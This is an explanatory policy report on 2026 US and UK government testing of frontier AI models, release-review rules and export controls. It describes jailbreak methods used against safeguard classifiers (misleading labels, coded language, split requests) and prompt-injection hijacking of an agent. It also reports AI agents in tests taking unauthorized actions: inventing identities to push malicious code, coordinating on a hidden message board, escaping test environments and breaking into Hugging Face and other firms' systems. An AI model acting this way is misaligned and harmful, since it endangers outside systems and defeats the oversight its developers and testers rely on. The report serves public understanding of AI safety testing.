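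CAISI's team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The team needed experts in both ordinary software security and AI, because the attack depended on combining both kinds of flaw. This supports the case for outside testers with a mix of skills, though a good private firm might have had the same mix. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. Customers were therefore probably exposed for a while, and the quick repair is better evidence for continued testing after release than for testing before it.

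The UK institute instead tested the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon. It started in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unfinished safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests. The testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past the safeguards on almost any harmful question. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again.

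They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to software changes, and others to changes in how the company enforced its rules or trained its filters. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were much stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods, and they set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

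The testing ran alongside development, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it delayed either product. OpenAI and the institute met about once a week.

Anthropic had CAISI and the UK institute attack its "constitutional classifiers", filters that watch for attempts to get around Claude's refusals. Both tested several versions, including some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers got past early filters with misleading labels, coded language and harmful requests broken into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. For one attack, it redesigned the whole safeguard system because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks.

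The testers also built software that improved its own attacks and turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defenses when it published its account.

It thinks the testers did better because they could practice on an unprotected model before moving on to protected ones, read internal documents, and see the filters' scores as they worked. Ordinary criminals have none of this access, so some of the weaknesses would have been hard for them to find. A foreign intelligence service, the kind of attacker governments worry about most, might have some of it if it had broken into the company.

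Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to disclose, and cooperation with governments makes them look responsible. NIST confirmed in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that its research had led to concrete improvements, so the companies aren't the only source for the main claim. But neither the companies nor the institutes said how many tests found nothing or how often a company rejected an institute's advice. It is also unknown whether criminals or foreign spies had already found the same flaws. Early testing probably helps companies fix weaknesses before a rival can use them, but the published record doesn't include a case where a rival was about to do so.

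In a later test in 2026, the UK institute ran 122 hacking exercises with AI agents and found a different kind of problem, recording 19 unauthorized actions in ten of the exercises. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

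The institute had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' hacking safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often customers would see such behavior. But it shows that government testers can find models that act against instructions, as well as models that help criminals. It also shows that a government test can endanger outsiders, as OpenAI's own tests did when its models broke into Hugging Face.

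### Goodwill and money

A company can stop cooperating at any time. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, a few weeks after the institute had reported on its tests of Mythos 5. Neither side has explained why. Anthropic restricted both models to selected American organizations, so that restriction alone doesn't seem to explain the refusal. The company had paused some outside hacking tests to tighten its security, which could be the reason. The British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

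CAISI's agreements also depend on companies' consent. Companies have reasons to keep consenting, since they get expert testing and would look reckless if they refused a test shortly before a disaster. But those reasons are weakest when a company expects embarrassing results, which is often when the public would most want a test.

CAISI is also very small for its job. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer reported a smaller gap in July. CAISI gets help from experts borrowed through the TRAINS Taskforce and from outside partners such as Scale AI, which has worked with it since February 2025, according to FedScoop.

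Testing is becoming harder as companies release more AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't examine every step the agent took could miss a serious mistake. Examining them takes time and staff, or other AI systems that the tester trusts.

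### Capture and political pressure

A tester that depends on companies for models, information and recruits may become too friendly with them, which economists call regulatory capture. OpenAI has lobbied to protect CAISI and wants it to lead frontier testing in place of the NSA, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports. The company may think civilian scientists would do the job better. It may also prefer a tester that publishes its methods, has long worked with OpenAI's staff and can't block a release.

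It is hard to prove whether industry has captured CAISI, but CAISI's record doesn't fit the accusation very well. It has published unflattering findings about American models, including OpenAI's. Anthropic has also proposed giving the government power to block Anthropic's own products, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted a lenient tester. OpenAI suggests requiring companies to publish findings, which would let outsiders judge for themselves.

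In 2026 the White House put more visible pressure on CAISI than the companies did. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April and lost the job after four days. The White House removed him after realizing he had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall replaced him and left in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. If most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, ruling them out leaves CAISI with few candidates.

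In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to take down the announcement of its May agreements and to stop publishing its model assessments while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. These details come from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing. David Sacks, then advising the White House, worried that an overzealous process could slow releases, whoever ran it.

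The ban can't have been complete, because CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July. But in August members of Congress asked why CAISI's reports on how safely some AI systems performed had stopped. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that in October CAISI issued ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules.

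By November, CAISI's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear the White House will soften or hide findings that would hurt the industry. Others say being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed report on how to get a weapon design out of a model would help people who want to build the weapon. Secrecy is harder to justify for summaries like those from 2025, which described weaknesses only after the companies had dealt with them. If the government publishes its tests of Chinese models but not its tests of American ones, foreign customers will have good reason to suspect that it is promoting American models.

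### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The argument for collaboration depends on a company being able to cooperate with the government on safety while still disagreeing with it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest test of this so far.

Anthropic had limited what the military could do with its models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and refused to lift the limits. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In March the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed officials to keep contractors from using its products in government work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different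 court.

Anthropic won in California in August, when federal judge Rita Lin ruled that its designation as a supply chain risk under a defense procurement law was "unlawful retaliation" for its public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

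Anthropic lost in Washington on September 25, when the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon had made that designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which officials have traditionally used against hostile or compromised suppliers. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks the contract allowed.

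The court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates that changed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

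The Pentagon reasonably wants commanders to know that the software they rely on in battle won't refuse a lawful order, and that a supplier can't change that without warning. The government could have met that concern by buying from someone else, whereas a blacklisting also affects contractors who had no part in the dispute.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to other developers. They all train their own models, can update them, and build in restrictions, some of which government testers have helped to strengthen. Anthropic differed from them in having an unresolved disagreement over the terms of use. After seeing this, a company might still share its models with CAISI but hesitate to tell another department that a planned use was unsafe. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, warning that the ruling would expose American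 companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Both sides of the court dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon have appealed to national strength. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the court that Anthropic's position improves the government's edge in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank close to Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

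The dispute has not ended Anthropic's work with CAISI. Two months after the Pentagon's designation, the Commerce Department confirmed that the testing agreement was still running. One part of the government was treating the company as a partner while another treated it as a threat. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that they blamed Burns's removal on the quarrel with Anthropic, which suggests that the dispute and the testing work can't stay completely separate.

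The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force for now, while a permanent injunction from the California court blocks the other one, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't ban Anthropic's products from the whole federal government. On November 18 the administration asked the full court not to rehear the case, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

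## How did concern about China shape the 2026 rules for releasing new models?

Fear of hacking led the U.S. government to write rules in 2026 for releasing new models, and concern about China mainly made those rules lighter. In May President Trump refused to sign an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, because he thought it might make the United States lose its lead. Twelve days later he signed nearly the same order with a 30-day limit. In September, after models from three American companies broke into outsiders' computers during tests, he and six companies agreed on safety controls that carry no penalties.

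### Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it had no plans to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security and often used to run firewalls, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine.

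Someone who finds a flaw like these can repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to 11 large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix the flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

British government testers confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73% of expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could solve any challenges at that level. Mythos was also the first model to take over the institute's simulated, undefended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

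American officials worried first about banks. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). Banks must guard against criminals as well as foreign governments, so officials would have had this concern even without any rivalry with China.

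In its announcement, Anthropic called Mythos another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and said governments should help assess the risks. It also expected other developers to have similar abilities before long. In July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 took over the same simulated network once in ten attempts. A close rival was therefore a reason to give defenders Mythos quickly, even if everyone else had to wait.

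The government was deciding who could use Mythos before it had rules for doing so. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from sharing the model with more companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government did not examine OpenAI's plans to widen access as closely. With a written procedure, the government might at least have treated the two companies alike.

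### The May draft

Trump's advisers disagreed about how strict the procedure should be. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Agencies also fought over who would do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep its leading role, while intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves.

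The resulting draft was mild. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints it in full, and most of it directs agencies to protect the government's own computers. Under one section, developers could have voluntarily given the government their most capable models up to 90 days before anyone else outside the company received them. The draft ruled out any mandatory license.

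Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the plan, according to Kahn. But *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reported that technology companies pushed to cut the review period from 90 days to 14. One industry source asked whether a company in the middle of a 90-day review could still share its model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), two legal scholars who supported the draft, accept in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the 90 days would have put companies that took part at a real disadvantage, because they would have released their models later than companies that didn't. They also doubt that CAISI had enough staff, because developers had recently released six models in three months.

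The delay caused by a review matters as much for competition among American companies as for competition with Chinese ones. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that submitted its model could lose up to three months to an American rival that skipped the review. American companies would therefore have wanted a short review even if China had no AI industry.

### Why Trump called off the signing

The White House invited executives to a May 21 signing ceremony for an AI executive order, then canceled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him at greater length, including remarks about jobs and his comment that the order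 "could have been a blocker".

David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, reportedly called Trump shortly before the cancellation. According to Politico, as summarized by Gizmodo, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary review might become mandatory. Officials had thought he supported the order.

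Earlier that month, Sacks had said on his podcast that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because developers were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. Anthropic was withholding Mythos, but nothing required the next developer of such a model to do the same.

The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build advanced models, had also persuaded Trump not to sign. Musk called the report false and said that Trump spoke to him only after deciding against the order. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places both conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

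Some explanations don't involve China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers" wanted, a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Several of Nextgov's sources said some chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Trump may well have believed what he said about China, but it would also have been a convenient reason for a president who dislikes regulation.

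### What changed by June 2

Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that their models would keep getting more powerful, so the White House couldn't put off a decision forever. Senior officials met at the White House on June 1, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he thought enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review. He signed it the next day without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026).

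BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two versions and found only two notable changes.

| | May draft | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest government access before release to partners | 90 days | 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in designing the process | Officials consult the director of NIST | Officials consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
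| Who decides which models count | NSA director | NSA director |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |

Critics of the May draft feared a hidden licensing system. The draft already contained a clause against licensing, so the critics did not gain that clause by stopping the signing. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

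The American lead over China did not change in those 12 days. The order that Trump signed still included a government review, so if any such review threatened that lead, this one did too. Concern about China can therefore explain at most why officials shortened the review by 60 days, and companies' complaints about the burden explain that at least as well.

Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 matters if a review delays a release by its full length. The best Chinese models are about six months behind, so a 90-day delay would use up half the lead and a 30-day delay a sixth. A shorter review is also easier to fit into time a company would have taken anyway. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for at least six weeks before the company announced it, long enough for a 30-day review but not a 90-day one.

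### How the release review works

Under the order, as printed in the Federal Register, several agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it, and are therefore "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Developers can ask the government about a model while they are still building it.

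The developer of a covered frontier model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organizations that get the model early so they can strengthen their own defenses. The developer and the government choose these partners together. In the order, Trump also said officials should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others, get such tools. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate their search for software flaws and distribute the fixes.

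If a company wants to give a new model to a group of banks on July 31, it could let the government start testing on July 1, on July 26, or not at all. The 30 days come before the partners get access, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The public may get the model much later or never. Any delay therefore first affects the defenders the order is meant to help.

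The order sets no pass mark and no penalty for refusing to take part. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the order also leaves open when the 30-day period begins, what would justify extending it and what happens when it ends.

The clause against mandatory licensing only stops officials from using this part of the order as authority for a license. It does not limit their other powers, and later in June the government used export controls to hold back two Anthropic models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also expects informal pressure on companies to take part, since one that stays out while its competitors join may look careless. The firm adds that foreign developers may not want to give their models to an American spy agency.

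Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that critics attacked the order from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called its voluntary nature a "fiction". Both could be right, because the order gives the government no legal way to compel a reckless company, but a company that depends on good relations with Washington may find it hard to refuse.

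### The secret framework

Trump gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials explained the framework to a group of invited companies and said the White House would not publish it.

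Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials want to see a version as close to release as possible. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company must limit its own employees' access.

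The limit on employees' use of a new model partly addresses METR's warning that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has it. It could also make the review much more burdensome for companies. A delayed release mostly reduces a company's sales, but a month without its newest model could slow its research on the next one. Officials who cared only about staying ahead of China would have had little reason to include this limit.

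The framework exempts open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. Chinese companies were unlikely to give the NSA early access to their models, so the exemption mainly affects American developers. Officials may have wanted American open-weight models to compete freely with those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, or they may have been responding to lobbying. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favors open models, had met Trump a week earlier. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

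The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Some of those it is supposed to help also dislike it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

The White House did not explain why it kept the framework secret. An official told Axios only that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. There is a good case for hiding the tests themselves. A developer that knew the tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which skills American officials fear most. De Mooy, who criticizes the secrecy, agrees that some technical details should stay classified.

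Trump's order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. De Mooy compares the review with export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that brought a product under those controls, so companies could tell whether their products were covered, but it kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes that the government likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the criteria for choosing partners, and a time limit on reviews, after which the developer may release the model. Developers could appeal, and the government would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took.

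Secrecy may also keep companies away. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Allied governments didn't know whether they could become trusted partners. Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to keep the framework secret "baffling", according to Fortune (2026).

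### Models that left their test environments

Trump's June order was about people who might use a model to hack. Over the summer, companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, without anyone asking them to attack those targets.

The OpenAI case was the most elaborate. Two OpenAI researchers described it in August at the Black Hat security conference, and Nolan summarizes an account of their talk. In early May, AI agents struggling with security tasks in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partly working attacks and divided up the work. OpenAI's models eventually escaped their isolated test environments, reached the internet and, in July, broke into Hugging Face.

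Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got online because Irregular, an outside company involved in the test, made a setup error. The model found a flaw in another firm's service, broke in and made changes. Irregular said Anthropic's cases involved the same type of error, and that Meta's model had not escaped from a secure environment. On August 4, hours after the White House briefing on the framework, OpenAI disclosed two more breaches.

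The 19 unauthorized actions in the British institute's tests, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were also different, because the testers had provided internet access on purpose.

Better network settings might have prevented the Anthropic and Meta incidents. OpenAI has a harder problem, because its agents found a way around barriers meant to contain them. The release review would probably have missed all of these cases. It measures how well a model can hack, not whether it stays within its limits. It also starts when a model is nearly ready for release, and the OpenAI agents began coordinating while the company was still testing an unreleased model.

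### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also signed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

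The companies promised four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models during training and use to make sure they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In the case of OpenAI's break-in, good monitoring might have caught the agents' message board in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor checks it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

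The Accord covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409. The companies agreed to monitor biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and to watch their models' alignment. But they did not agree to give the government any access, and the Accord has no waiting period, so a company could keep every promise in it without delaying a release.

It also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. But the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already asked for binding rules.

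Concern about China probably shaped the Accord's form more than its content. The Accord mentions models that hack by themselves because of the test incidents, but Trump's view of the race with China helps explain why it does not slow any developer down. When researchers and some industry leaders called for slower development, he replied that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and said "Whoever wins AI wins". He also objected to new AI rules in general, so he might have chosen self-policing even without concern about China.

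On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The Accord got its first deadlines on December 3, when officials met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee will "aim" to meet and review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to check are settled. Reuters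 mentions no penalty for missing either date.

### The midterm elections

Trump made most of these decisions in the months before the congressional elections of November 3, when voters, including many Republicans, were becoming more hostile to AI. In the week of the canceled signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Kahn cites a poll of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the poll, and the questions' wording may have increased these majorities.

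There is little direct evidence that Trump acted for electoral reasons, though the timing fits. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested in May that falling poll numbers might make him more willing to act against the industry, and he signed the Accord five weeks before the vote. But WIRED attributed the June order's return to senior aides and the companies' acceptance of 30 days, and didn't mention the election. If Trump had mainly been trying to please Bannon's side of the party, he would probably have made testing mandatory.

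Elections may therefore help explain why Trump acted at all in 2026, though the fear of hacking was reason enough on its own. They don't explain why he kept every measure voluntary, which he did because of his worry about losing the lead to China, the industry's lobbying, and his own dislike of regulation.

The Accord's deadlines came after the vote, but they may still be related to its result. Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, three days after the date by which each company must have an auditor. Companies that meet the first deadline will be able to tell the new majority that they are already policing themselves.

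## What happened when the U.S. government held models or research back?

At least three times in 2026, U.S. officials went beyond voluntary testing. In June, the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted customers. In the fall, according to press reports, the NSA asked AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption. Officials had a plausible danger in mind each time, but they never published the standard they were applying. Of the three actions, the Anthropic order was the least suited to the danger it was meant to address.

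### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defenders.

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

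Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why Americans lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for all users and left its other models running. Anthropic's statements give the following dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
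| June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern | The order arrives, and Anthropic begins shutting off access |
| June 26 | The government lets some U.S. organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The controls lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for about 19. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. On June 30 Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about the partners' access, even though the law no longer required a license.

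### How using a model can count as an export

Under U.S. rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country, because an engineer who has studied a design can take the knowledge home. Permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

Commerce can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a license, without asking for public comment first. Just Security says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

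The law probably does not reach that far. A Fable 5 user sends questions and gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that a competitor can copy a model through its answers. But a company can give a foreigner in the United States a finished program without making a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

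Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but he applied the restriction to all foreigners, including citizens of close allies.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal position plausible but incomplete. Export law most clearly covers a model's weights, which customers never receive. Controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people the company needed to fix the problem. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but that wouldn't easily justify banning every foreign user. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

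### What the government feared

Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his letter. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Former White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the bypass as serious enough to help make a cyberweapon work. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response.

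Anthropic disputed the severity of the problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known. The company later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher quoted by The Record, argued that the model had not really escaped its safeguards, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is what defenders do every day.

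These comparisons come from a company that wanted its models back. They show only that Amazon's examples added little to what attackers could already do, and they don't rule out that someone could have taken the bypass further. Officials had some reason to worry, because Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

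Even so, the order was an odd remedy, because a bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. Otherwise, the company could have obeyed it and kept serving Americans with the same faulty safeguards. The order also didn't affect other models that could find the same flaws, including a Chinese one that Commerce had no power to shut down.

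### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. CyberScoop expected the filter to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own technical testers did not think the original safeguards were weak. Before the release, U.S. and British government testers, private groups and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the original safeguards. Despite this cooperation, Anthropic received an order three days after the release.

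On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic published more detailed promises on the day the controls ended. It said it would give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and work with other companies on a voluntary security standard.

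Some of these promises extended work that Anthropic was already doing with CAISI. It isn't known whether Commerce would have lifted the controls without them, but Anthropic was negotiating under threat of criminal penalties, so the promises weren't entirely voluntary.

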